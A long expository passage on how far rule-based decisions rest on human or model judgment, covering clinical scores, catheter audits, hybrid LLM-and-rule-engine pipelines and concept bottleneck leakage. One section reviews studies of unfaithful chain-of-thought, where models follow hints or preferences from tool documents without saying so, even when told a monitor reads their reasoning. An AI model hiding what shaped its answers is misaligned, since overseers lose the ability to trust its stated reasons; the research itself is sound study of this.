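The intraclass correlation in the London column compares the variation between readers of the same patient with the variation across all patients, and 1 again means perfect agreement. Niven and colleagues rate the overall 0.91 as excellent and conclude that doctors and nurses of any grade can use the score. Agreement on history was poor, even though they had offered the staff an hour of training in scoring it. The overall correlation was high partly because age and troponin add points on which nobody disagrees. For history, ECG and risk factors together,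 it was 0.78.

Physicians can also agree well on the total and still reach different decisions about many patients. In Oregon, the two physicians agreed on whether a patient was at low risk in 84.2% of cases, so they disagreed on about 49 of the 311 patients.

Pawlukiewicz and colleagues cite two especially low kappas for history, 0.14 and 0.10, from earlier work. The first is from the Nashville study, which reports it as 0.13. Nine of the 33 patients were at high risk according to the emergency physician's notes but at low risk according to the cardiologist's. Neither doctor wrote with the score in mind, so some of the disagreement may only reflect details missing from the notes.

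The 0.10 comes from *A Prospective Evaluation of Clinical HEART Score Agreement, Accuracy, and Adherence* (Soares, Knee and colleagues, 2021), which compared the scores of 53 working clinicians with scores that researchers calculated for the same 336 patients. The clinicians judged the history as they normally would, while the researchers added a point for each of seven worrying features, such as heavy pain or sweating, and subtracted one for each of five reassuring features, such as sharp pain. Totals of −2 or less became 0 on the HEART history item, totals from −1 to 3 became 1, and higher totals became 2.

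The two methods put 73 patients on different sides of the low-risk threshold. According to REBEL EM, 43 of these patients had a research score of 3 and a clinician's score of 4. The methods disagreed most often on the history item.

The count is a good example of what Davis called structuring discretion, and it would be easy to automate. But the clinicians' scores put all 30 patients who went on to have a serious heart problem above the low-risk line, while the researchers' scores put four of them below it. The clinicians did this partly by scoring more people as at risk (their specificity was 27.8%, compared with 34.6%). The study was too small to settle which method is safer, but it suggests that replacing a judgment with a fixed definition can remove useful information as well as noise.

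Clinicians may also score one item using information that belongs under another. *Evaluation of Providers' Assessment of Clinical History When Using the HEART Score*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, found that 79.1% of cardiologists and 85.1% of emergency clinicians overestimated the history item when the survey compared a patient who had already had a coronary artery procedure with one who had high blood pressure. Known artery disease already earns points under risk factors, so a doctor who lets it raise the history score counts it twice. The log would show the two items and their values, but not the double counting.

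### Patients the rule was not made for

A clinical decision rule can give the wrong result even when every item is scored correctly, if the rule does not apply to the patient. The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC) are eight items, including age, pulse and previous clots. A patient who passes all eight needs neither a D-dimer test nor a scan. But Saito and colleagues describe PERC as a rule for patients whom a doctor already considers to be at very low risk, a judgment that is not one of the eight items.

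Two patients can both pass all eight PERC items even though the doctor thought embolism very unlikely in one and strongly suspected it in the other. PERC rules out embolism only in the first patient, but a log that starts with the eight items would be identical for both. A pipeline could record the doctor's estimate as a ninth condition. If a model supplied that estimate, the most important judgment in the rule would be made without examining the patient.

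HEART is likewise meant only for chest pain that might come from the heart. The patient's history supplies a fifth of the maximum score, and Niven and colleagues point out that it also helps determine whether the pain might be cardiac, and so whether HEART should be used. They trained staff to score patients but not to select them, and researchers did the recruiting, so the high overall agreement applies only to patients whom someone had already judged eligible.

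Using a score on a population for which it wasn't validated can change the risk that each band represents. *Combining lung ultrasound and Wells score for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* (Zotzmann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) applied the three-band Wells score to 20 intensive-care patients with severe COVID-19, a disease for which nobody had validated it. Ten patients were in the low band, ten in the moderate band and none in the high band, but scans found an embolism in 12 of the 20. At least two of the ten low-band patients must therefore have had one, a rate of 20% or more, compared with 1.3% in the low band of the large study the paper cites. The group is tiny, and the usual percentages did not carry over because it consisted only of patients sick enough to need intensive care.

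To reduce variation between observers, Zotzmann and colleagues had one intensive-care doctor rescore all 20 patients. This is reasonable in a small study, but it only hides disagreement between readers, as using a single model does in a pipeline.

### One checklist, three audits

*Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026) measured how much an audit's result depends on who reads the records. Urinary catheters cause infections, and the risk grows with each day of use, so hospitals check how many patients had no good reason to get one. A single auditor typically compares the records with a list of valid reasons and reports the percentage of inappropriate catheters. Managers may then use this figure to compare departments or to show that an improvement programme worked.

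Three emergency specialists at a Turkish hospital independently audited the same 117 patients, with the same records and the same ten-item checklist. Nine items were valid reasons, and the tenth was "no valid indication". As a formula, a catheter was inappropriate if

not (reason 1 or reason 2 or … or reason 9)

The lenient specialist found one inappropriate catheter (0.9%), the senior specialist ten (8.5%) and the strict specialist 30 (25.6%). All three judged the catheter inappropriate in only one patient, and for another 29, about a quarter of the group, the verdict depended on who did the audit.

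Two of the nine reasons caused most of the disagreement. One was the need to measure urine output every hour in a critically ill patient. The lenient specialist accepted it for 89 patients, the senior specialist for 74 and the strict specialist for 68. The form gave examples, such as shock and sepsis, but did not define how ill a patient had to be, so the specialists apparently applied different thresholds.

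The other was neurogenic bladder, a loss of bladder control caused by damage to the nervous system. The lenient specialist accepted it for 44 patients, the senior specialist for six and the strict specialist for none. A difference in strictness is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The form listed stroke, the most common diagnosis in the group, as a possible cause. The lenient specialist seems to have treated the diagnosis as enough, while the other two also required evidence that the condition had affected the bladder. Çetin and Danış consider both readings of the form defensible, so this item was ambiguous in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' sense.

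To find out how much this one item mattered, the researchers replaced the lenient specialist's 117 answers about neurogenic bladder with the senior specialist's, left every other answer unchanged and applied the formula again. Four more patients now had no valid reason, because neurogenic bladder was the only one the lenient specialist had accepted for them. In a second calculation, the researchers removed the item for everyone.

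| Inappropriate catheters | Lenient specialist | Senior specialist | Strict specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1 (0.9%) | 10 (8.5%) | 30 (25.6%) |
| Lenient specialist's answers on neurogenic bladder replaced | 5 (4.3%) | 10 (8.5%) | 30 (25.6%) |
| Neurogenic bladder removed for everyone | 10 (8.5%) | 15 (12.8%) | 30 (25.6%) |

The highest rate was originally 30 times the lowest. Replacement reduced this ratio to six and removal reduced it to three, and Çetin and Danış conclude that most of the spread comes from how one specialist applied one item. This is true of the ratio, but the ratio is very sensitive when the lowest count is a single patient. The difference between the highest and lowest rates shrank much less, from 24.8 percentage points to 21.4 with replacement and 17.1 with removal. Neither calculation changed the strict specialist's 30 verdicts.

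The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results, and borrowing the senior specialist's answers was bound to move the lenient specialist's rate towards the senior specialist's. The senior specialist's answers are themselves only a third opinion. The specialists had no joint training session before the audit, so a better-prepared team might have agreed more. The technique is still useful and takes little work. Anyone with two sets of condition values and the formula can swap one column at a time and see which condition changes the outcome.

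### Why the agreement looked high

Across all 1,170 answers (117 patients times ten items), the lenient specialist agreed with the senior specialist 91.2% of the time and the strict specialist did so 94.0% of the time. Most of these answers were an obvious no, because a typical patient had only one reason for a catheter. The verdict depends on the few patients for whom a specialist rejects all nine reasons, and those patients hardly affect an average over 1,170 answers.

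Looking only at the verdicts doesn't entirely solve the problem, because inappropriate catheters were rare. The lenient and senior specialists gave these verdicts:

| | Senior: inappropriate | Senior: appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: inappropriate | 1 | 0 |
| Lenient: appropriate | 9 | 107 |

They agreed on 108 of 117 patients, or 92.3%. But the lenient specialist called 116 catheters appropriate and the senior specialist 107, so even random verdicts in those proportions would nearly always match. Chance agreement is

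(1/117 × 10/117) + (116/117 × 107/117) = 0.907

and kappa is (0.923 − 0.907) / (1 − 0.907), which comes to 0.17 before rounding the inputs. When one category is rare, kappa can be very low despite few disagreements.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed the AC1 coefficient for such cases. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement, which for two categories is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of patients the two readers put in the rare category. Here q is 11/234, or 0.047, so chance agreement is only 0.09 and AC1 is 0.92.

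The same four numbers therefore give "slight" agreement by one coefficient and nearly perfect agreement by the other. Çetin and Danış recommend reporting both for each item because they measure different things. For neurogenic bladder, kappa was −0.03, about the same as for items that hardly ever applied, whereas AC1 correctly placed it among the two worst items. For the verdict, a plain count is more informative than either coefficient. The lenient specialist identified one of the ten patients whom the senior specialist considered inappropriately catheterised.

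A dominant category may also explain why two measures of agreement from the HEART comparison by Soares and colleagues differ so much. Clinicians and researchers gave the same history score to 72% of patients, but Pawlukiewicz and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.10.

### Where a calculator helps

A hybrid design can work very well for rules that depend mainly on plain facts. SCORE2 is a European formula that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and two cholesterol values. Doctors then convert the resulting percentage into one of three risk categories, using thresholds that depend on age. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on this task with 30 invented patient notes,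 each in Portuguese and English. Three senior cardiologists supplied the reference answers.

The models extracted the traditional risk factors almost perfectly, with F1 scores from 0.97 to 0.99. Their scores were lower, from 0.58 to 0.82, for risk modifiers, which are further findings that can affect a doctor's assessment, such as sleep apnoea or a family history of early heart disease. Family history had the lowest score of any single modifier, 0.32, but only one of the 30 patients had it, so that score is weak evidence. Modifiers often depend on context or have less standard definitions, so extracting them takes more judgment.

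The final risk categories were much less accurate than the extracted facts. Agreement with the cardiologists (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.40 to 0.69, and ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. Many answers were also internally inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's risk category matched its own risk percentage in only 15 of 40 answers.

For the 20 patients to whom SCORE2 applied, Ferreira Santos and colleagues then entered the facts each model had extracted into a spreadsheet with the official formula and thresholds. Weighted kappa for these patients had ranged from 0.15 to 0.61 when the models did everything themselves. With the spreadsheet, it was between 0.85 and 0.90 for all eleven models. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest, improved from 0.15 to 0.87.

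The weakest model ended up performing nearly as well as the strongest, whereas in von Cossel's hate-speech test, models using the same tree performed very differently. This is probably because a cholesterol value is either in the note or not, while deciding whether a post incites hatred takes judgment. A rule engine removes differences in how models apply a rule, so few differences remain when the models all read the facts correctly.

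The size of the improvement depends partly on how the test was designed. The prompt did not include the SCORE2 formula, the thresholds or the detailed exceptions, so the models had to recall them from training. The models are now old, and a current one could probably calculate the score by writing a few lines of code. The patients were invented, and their notes were tidier than most real ones. Clinicians also found the task hard, and the eight who classified the same patients had weighted kappas from 0.15 to 0.93.

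The spreadsheet also left out two of the harder judgments, extracting risk modifiers and deciding eligibility. SCORE2 does not use the modifiers, so mistakes in extracting them could not affect the recalculated result, and the researchers already knew which 20 patients were eligible. A working pipeline would first have to recognise people with diabetes, chronic kidney disease, existing artery disease or an inherited cholesterol disorder, who go directly into a risk category without the formula. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 made no mistakes about this. Gemini 2.0 Flash applied the formula to 15% of the cases that should have been exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly withheld it in 55% of the eligible cases. Its extracted facts gave a kappa of 0.90 in the spreadsheet, but in a real pipeline those cases would never have reached the calculator.

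## Whether the recorded reason is what decided the case

When a spreadsheet calculates a patient's risk category, anyone can confirm that the category follows from the recorded cholesterol and blood pressure. The reasons in the travel log are harder to confirm. Suppose the insurer had refused the gallbladder claim and recorded that the illness was not sudden. An ombudsman could ask whether the policy allows a refusal on that ground, and whether the system applied the suddenness rule or reached the refusal some other way and cited the rule afterwards. The field labelled "sudden" might even hold something other than a judgment about suddenness.

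A stated reason is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. A manager who cites lateness when dismissing an employee, but really wants to give the job to a friend, may have given a legally sound reason that is not faithful. An official who admits refusing a permit out of dislike for the applicant has given a faithful reason that no law supports.

### Whether the cited rule supports the outcome

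CalFresh is California's version of the main US food-assistance programme. When a county ends someone's benefits, it must send a notice explaining the legal basis. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks these explanations against the state's regulations.

A language model translates each regulation into a logical rule, which the system stores with its section number. The model then translates the county's explanation into the same vocabulary. A solver tests whether the rules, the explanation, the facts of the case and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules, so a reviewer knows which sections to check.

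In their worked example, a county ended benefits for a person living alone because the household's gross income was over the limit. The claimant received $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The explanation and the outcome were consistent with the regulation. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the section on income.

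The same test covered 50 appeal cases about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, each paired with a copy that had the opposite outcome. The solver classified about 98% of the 100 versions correctly. It was less accurate at identifying the relevant sections, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

These contradictions were easy to spot, since most people can see without a solver that a high income is no reason to approve a claim. Nearly all the original explanations passed, so the test gives little idea of how often the system would catch a subtle legal mistake in a real notice. Each case also depended on a single provision.

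The check can't verify the recorded facts either. Suppose the county had misread a payment record, and the claimant's unemployment benefits were really $1,300 a month. The total would be $2,028.11, below the limit, and the claimant should have remained eligible. The notice would still pass the check, because the solver takes the recorded income as given. In the real case, the claimant had a hearing and did not dispute the figures.

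The hearing decision also mentions two gross income limits, $1,354 ordinarily and $2,082 for households with a special eligibility status. This claimant's income was over both. For a person with an income of $1,800, the outcome would depend on which limit applied, and a notice that mentioned only "the gross income limit" would not show which one that was.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note that a failed check shows only that the explanation does not justify the decision, which may still be right. They also accept that their formal rules can't fully capture the open-textured standards in welfare law. The check is still worth running before a notice goes out, because it can catch a reason that would not justify the outcome even if it were true. But it won't detect when an agency decides on other grounds and then cites a provision that fits.

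### Reasons from a list

New York's police faced a similar problem. After stopping someone in the street, an officer ticked boxes on a form to record the reasons, such as "furtive movements" or being in a high-crime area. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), federal judge Shira Scheindlin considered the records of 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. The Constitution required reasonable suspicion for each stop.

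Jeffrey Fagan, the plaintiffs' expert, sorted the stops by whether the ticked boxes, if accurate, would amount to reasonable suspicion. Even on that assumption, at least 200,000 stops fell short. The judge thought the true number of stops without reasonable suspicion was probably much higher, partly because the forms contained only the officers' accounts. One officer testified that a furtive movement could include changing direction or being fidgety.

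Like the CalFresh check, Fagan's test checks whether the stated reason would be good enough if true. It could not identify an officer who stopped someone on a hunch and ticked "furtive movements" afterwards. About 88% of the stops led to no arrest or summons. That casts doubt on the ticked reasons in general, but it does not prove any one of them false, because a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be mistaken.

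When a form has a short list of approved reasons, the person filling it in can easily find one that will pass. The court ordered the police to add space on their form for a written account, which gives a reviewer details to compare with other evidence. A hybrid pipeline's log has the same weakness as the old form if it stores only "true" or "false" for each condition.

### Naming a rule and applying it

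A system can also cite a suitable rule without applying it correctly. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested this with a score for pulmonary embolism that, unlike the Wells score, does not ask for the doctor's overall opinion. It gives points for these findings:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 3 |
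| Surgery or a leg fracture in the past month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Pulse of 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Pulse of 95 or more | 5 |
| Tenderness along a deep leg vein and swelling of one leg | 4 |

A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 10 intermediate and 11 or more high. A 72-year-old who has a pulse of 104, has had a previous clot and is coughing up blood scores 1 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 11 points, which is high risk.

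The score has seven yes-or-no findings and three pulse bands, so there are 2⁷ × 3 = 384 possible patients. Heston and Hwang described each one to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked for a one-word answer of low, intermediate or high. They never named the score or told the model to use it. The model classified all 384 patients twice under each of two wordings, which produced 1,536 answers. One wording stated whether each finding was present or absent, and the other listed only the findings that were present and added that anything unlisted was absent.

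In a separate task, the researchers listed the findings and asked how many points each should get. The model gave the published points in all 20 attempts. In the main task, it often ignored the request for a single word and showed its reasoning. It named a Geneva score in 91% of those answers. The results, averaged over the two runs, were:

| Measure | Every finding listed as present or absent | Only present findings listed |
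|---|---|---|
| Same risk category as the score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients whom the model called low risk | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Same category in both runs | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Correct totals, where the researchers could check | 104 of 197 (52.8%) | 89 of 97 (91.8%) |

The model could recall the points in the Geneva score and usually chose to use it without being told to, but under one wording it got nearly half of the checkable totals wrong. A log entry of "Geneva score, low risk" would look the same whether the total was right or wrong. Of the 101 wrong totals, 17 matched a simplified version of the score, so the model may have correctly applied that version instead.

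Some answers could not have come from any such score. Heston and Hwang compared pairs of patients in which one had all of the other's findings and at least one more. If findings only add points, the patient with more findings can't belong in a lower category. The model put that patient in a lower category in 2.3% to 3.3% of the 12,738 comparisons. Heston and Hwang think that long lists of absent findings pulled its estimates down, but the two wordings also differed in length and density, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

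The figures for totals come from only 294 of the 1,536 answers, because the rest contained no total that the researchers could check. Asking for a one-word answer discouraged the model from doing the sum properly. The researchers wrote the second wording after seeing the results of the first, and they tested one model on one score. The patients were invented, and unusual combinations counted as much as common ones, so the percentages don't predict error rates in a hospital. The model was free to use its own judgment, so a category that differed from the score's was not necessarily a medical mistake. Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could run code.

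A hybrid pipeline mostly avoids this problem because the rule engine adds up the points, so the recorded rule is the one that produced the outcome. The engine can't ensure this kind of match when the model judges whether a condition is met. If the log includes the model's explanation of why an illness was not sudden, nothing in the pipeline guarantees that the explanation reflects how the model reached that judgment.

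### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. An audit trail can store this text beside each condition value, but how useful the text is depends on whether it mentions what influenced the answer.

Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than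 reasoning that mentioned it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with twelve openly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions both without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint. Hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training and model family explained more of this variation than model size did.

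A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out a lot. Either way, a pipeline that stores only the final explanation may lose most of these admissions. The rates also depend on how acknowledgments are counted. In earlier work, Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

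In a working pipeline, an improper influence is more likely to come from a document in the file than from a hint in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference. Its scenarios include a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Information about a person's preferences, for instance that they are conservative, reached the model either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. In some versions a summary stated the preference directly, and in others the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

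They counted an answer as openly tailored only if the reasoning stated an intention to fit it to the preference. A passing mention was not enough. They then calculated how often a model adopted a preference without saying so:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the intention)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those don't state the intention, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In all 15 models, unstated adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for documents returned by a tool. The models also stated the intention less often when they had to infer the preference.

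Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source, the difference between tools and user messages shrank in seven models and grew in four. In some of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models became less open about preferences in user messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

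The insurer's file could easily contain this kind of influence. If an internal email mentions a manager's worry about the cost of surgery abroad, the model might answer "not sudden" more readily but give only the timing of the pain as its reason. The experiment tested opinions and styles of advice, where tailoring can be harmless, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with condition judgments.

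*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which is closer to the task of reading a file, examines cases where models overrode a source document they should have followed. On documents chosen to provoke this conflict, 65.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning texts argued that the source was wrong before the model departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without any sign in its reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful 81.3% of the time. A reviewer who read Claude's reasoning without seeing the original instruction could take it for responsible caution.

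Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard tests, for example when models used different arguments to support the same answer to logically contradictory questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it, although models can keep writing long after reaching an answer. A long calculation probably requires written reasoning. But a model can classify an illness as "not sudden" without writing anything, so its explanation of that answer deserves less trust.

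### Testing a reason by changing the case

A more direct way to test a stated reason is to change the case and see whether the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B read a program containing a function that picks a random whole number. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, typically as 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, whatever explanation the model might have given.

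An insurer could test the gallbladder claim the same way. Suppose the recorded reason for finding that the illness was not sudden is the ten days of mild discomfort. The insurer could delete the discomfort from the clinic letter and run the case 30 times. If the model still returned "false" every time, the discomfort was not necessary for that answer. The insurer could then restore the letter and lower the cost of the surgery. If the answer changed to "true", cost had influenced a condition that should not depend on it.

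A full investigation in the study took 5 to 15 such edits and cost about $1 to $2, which is affordable for a disputed claim. But an investigation can only test causes that somebody thinks of, and one edit may change several things at once. The insurer also needs the same version of the model that made the original decision. Karvonen and colleagues found that the written explanations from their investigations were often compelling but probably wrong or incomplete in many cases, so they based their evaluations only on the measured effects of the edits.

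They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace some of this work. An AI system tried to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour, with or without one of three such tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that the feature caused the behaviour.

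### Conditions that carry other information

Even if the outcome depends entirely on the recorded conditions, a condition may not mean what its name suggests. Researchers have studied this most closely in concept bottleneck models, which make a decision in two stages:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

In a concept bottleneck model that recognizes birds, a function g takes a photograph x and predicts a set of named concepts c, such as "has a red wing". A second function f then predicts the species y from those concepts. A hybrid pipeline has the same structure, with the model as g and the rule engine as f, except that people write the rules in f, which a concept bottleneck model usually learns from examples.

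The design is attractive because a person can inspect the concepts and correct them. But the predicted concepts can carry extra information about the outcome, which researchers call leakage. Suppose an insurer trains such a model on 100 old claims, with "sudden" as the only concept, and its staff used to pay for sudden illnesses only if the treatment was cheap:

| 25 claims of each kind | Staff decision | Model's score for "sudden" |
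|---|---|---|
| Sudden, cheap | Paid | 0.9 |
| Sudden, expensive | Refused | 0.7 |
| Gradual, cheap | Refused | 0.3 |
| Gradual, expensive | Refused | 0.1 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "true", the model is right about suddenness every time. But f can learn to pay only when the score is above 0.8, which reproduces all 100 staff decisions. The score carries information about cost as well as suddenness. No method could get more than 75 decisions right from the true yes-or-no values alone, because half of the 50 sudden claims were paid and half refused. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy above that limit, which here is 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25.

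A claims handler could discover the problem by accident. After confirming that an expensive illness was sudden, the handler changes the value for "sudden" from 0.7 to 1. The system then pays a claim it would have refused, even though "sudden" counted as true at both values.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an early remedy, which is to pass only yes-or-no values to the second stage. Many hybrid pipelines already do this. In the example, 0.9 and 0.7 would both become "true", and the information about cost would disappear. But the cost can still influence whether g outputs true or false. Comparing its outputs with correct labels would expose this in a clear case, but not in a borderline one such as the gallbladder claim, where either answer is defensible.

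Researchers have several other tests for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer carry information about the image or the outcome, and then retrains the model. If the predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% with ten categories, and any accuracy above that is leakage.

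*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage, which is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the outcome than the true concept does. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version 0.108. A third design scored 0.002, but it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that the displayed concepts produced the decision.

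Some researchers defend some leakage because restricting a model to its named concepts can make it substantially less accurate (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). This argument is reasonable for identifying birds, where a list of 50 features may leave out something useful. It is much weaker for an insurer, which may refuse a claim only on grounds in the policy and can't justify a decision with unnamed information.

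Leakage also makes human corrections less dependable. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird-recognition models that used 50 named concepts and an extra channel of unlabelled information. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With an existing remedy, which trains a model to do well once every concept is correct, 91.2% of the orders still made the predictions worse at some point than they were before any correction. A new remedy, which penalises any single correction that makes the predictions worse, reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

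Partial corrections can also produce a wrong outcome under a fixed rule with no leakage. The travel rule is A and B and (C or D). Suppose the policy covered the trip, the illness was not sudden and the notice was prompt, but the model wrongly answered false for A and true for B. The engine correctly refuses the claim. If a reviewer corrects only A, the record becomes more accurate, but the engine pays a claim it should have refused.

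### Right outcomes from wrong conditions

The two errors in that example happen to cancel out, but a model can also learn errors that do so every time. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains these reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gets the outcome right and obeys its rules but assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts.

Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the system learns only whether stopping was correct, not what was in the picture. It could then confuse pedestrians with red lights:

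| What is on the road | Recorded: pedestrian | Recorded: red light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | False | False | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian only | False | True | Stop (correct) |
| Red light only | True | False | Stop (correct) |
| Both | True | True | Stop (correct) |

The outcome is right in all four situations, but the conditions are wrong in two. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its log records a red light as the reason. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every combination.

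The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose an ambulance uses the same system, with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the system records a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

There can be many possible shortcuts. To get every outcome right, the system must record "neither" when the road is clear, but in each of the other three situations it can record any of the three combinations that make the car stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning the conditions, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

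The travel rule has 16 combinations of true and false, of which three lead to payment and 13 to refusal. The same calculation gives 3³ × 13¹³ − 1 shortcuts, or about eight quadrillion. Most would be too strange for a real model to learn, but an insurer that checked only whether claims were correctly paid or refused could not rule out any of them.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In the driving rule, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" does not change the outcome. One way to look for shortcuts is to train several systems on the same outcomes and compare their condition values. If the systems disagree, the outcomes did not determine what the conditions mean, but systems that agree may still share a shortcut.

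The most direct remedy is to label the conditions as well as the outcomes, but this takes a lot of work. Adding a second task takes less. Suppose a system learns to read handwritten digits only from their sums, and its examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Teaching it the products as well rules this out, because 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. But a system that swapped 4 and 5 would still get the sums and products right.

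A labelled picture of a 4 would settle that too. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) develops this approach by tying each concept to a few typical examples, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image for each digit. These methods work well when the examples of a concept resemble one another, but real scenes are harder. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on real driving images, including labelled concepts and typical examples, and none prevented every shortcut.

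A large language model has seen the word "sudden" in many contexts, so it is unlikely to confuse the word completely with another condition. Marconato and colleagues expect this broad training to offer some protection, but they also cite cases in which language models solved a task accurately with badly grounded concepts. An insurer could reintroduce the problem by revising its prompt until the outcomes matched past decisions. If staff had refused some claims because they were expensive, the revised prompt might lead the model to record those illnesses as "not sudden", and its outcomes would still agree closely with the staff's decisions.

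To detect this, the insurer would need people to judge each condition separately, without seeing the outcome. Labelled examples would help with clear cases of sudden illness, but in the gallbladder case the insurer would be deciding what "sudden" means by choosing a label.

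## Measuring how much of an outcome rests on judgment

If an insurer asks two people to judge each condition of the travel rule separately, they will sometimes disagree. Only some of these disagreements affect whether a traveller gets paid. The insurer can make a first estimate of how much they matter from two numbers for each condition.

### Disagreement and pivotal rates

A rule engine computes the outcome as a function R(c₁, ..., cₖ), where each c is the value of one condition. A condition's disagreement rate, d, is how often two readers give it different values in the same case. Its pivotal rate, p, is how often reversing its value alone would reverse the outcome. In the gallbladder claim, A, B and D were pivotal, but C was not, because the delay was excusable.

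Multiplying the two rates for each condition and adding the results gives an estimate of how often the readers' outcomes will differ:

share of outcomes that differ ≈ d₁p₁ + d₂p₂ + ... + dₖpₖ

Suppose the policy covers the trip in every claim, and B, C and D are true in 70%, 60% and 50% of claims, independently of one another. B is then pivotal whenever C or D is true, which happens in 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of claims. The other rates follow in the same way:

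| Condition | Readers differ (d) | Pivotal when | Pivotal rate (p) | d × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, policy covered the trip | 0% | B is true, and C or D is true | 0.56 | 0% |
| B, illness was sudden | 10% | C or D is true | 0.80 | 8.0% |
| C, notice was prompt | 10% | B is true and D is false | 0.35 | 3.5% |
| D, delay was excusable | 20% | B is true and C is false | 0.28 | 5.6% |
| Total | | | | 17.1% |

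The readers disagree about excuses twice as often as about suddenness, but suddenness accounts for nearly half of the total. If the insurer could halve only one of these disagreement rates, it should choose the one for suddenness (B), which would lower the estimate by 4 percentage points. Halving the rate for excuses (D) would lower it by 2.8 points.

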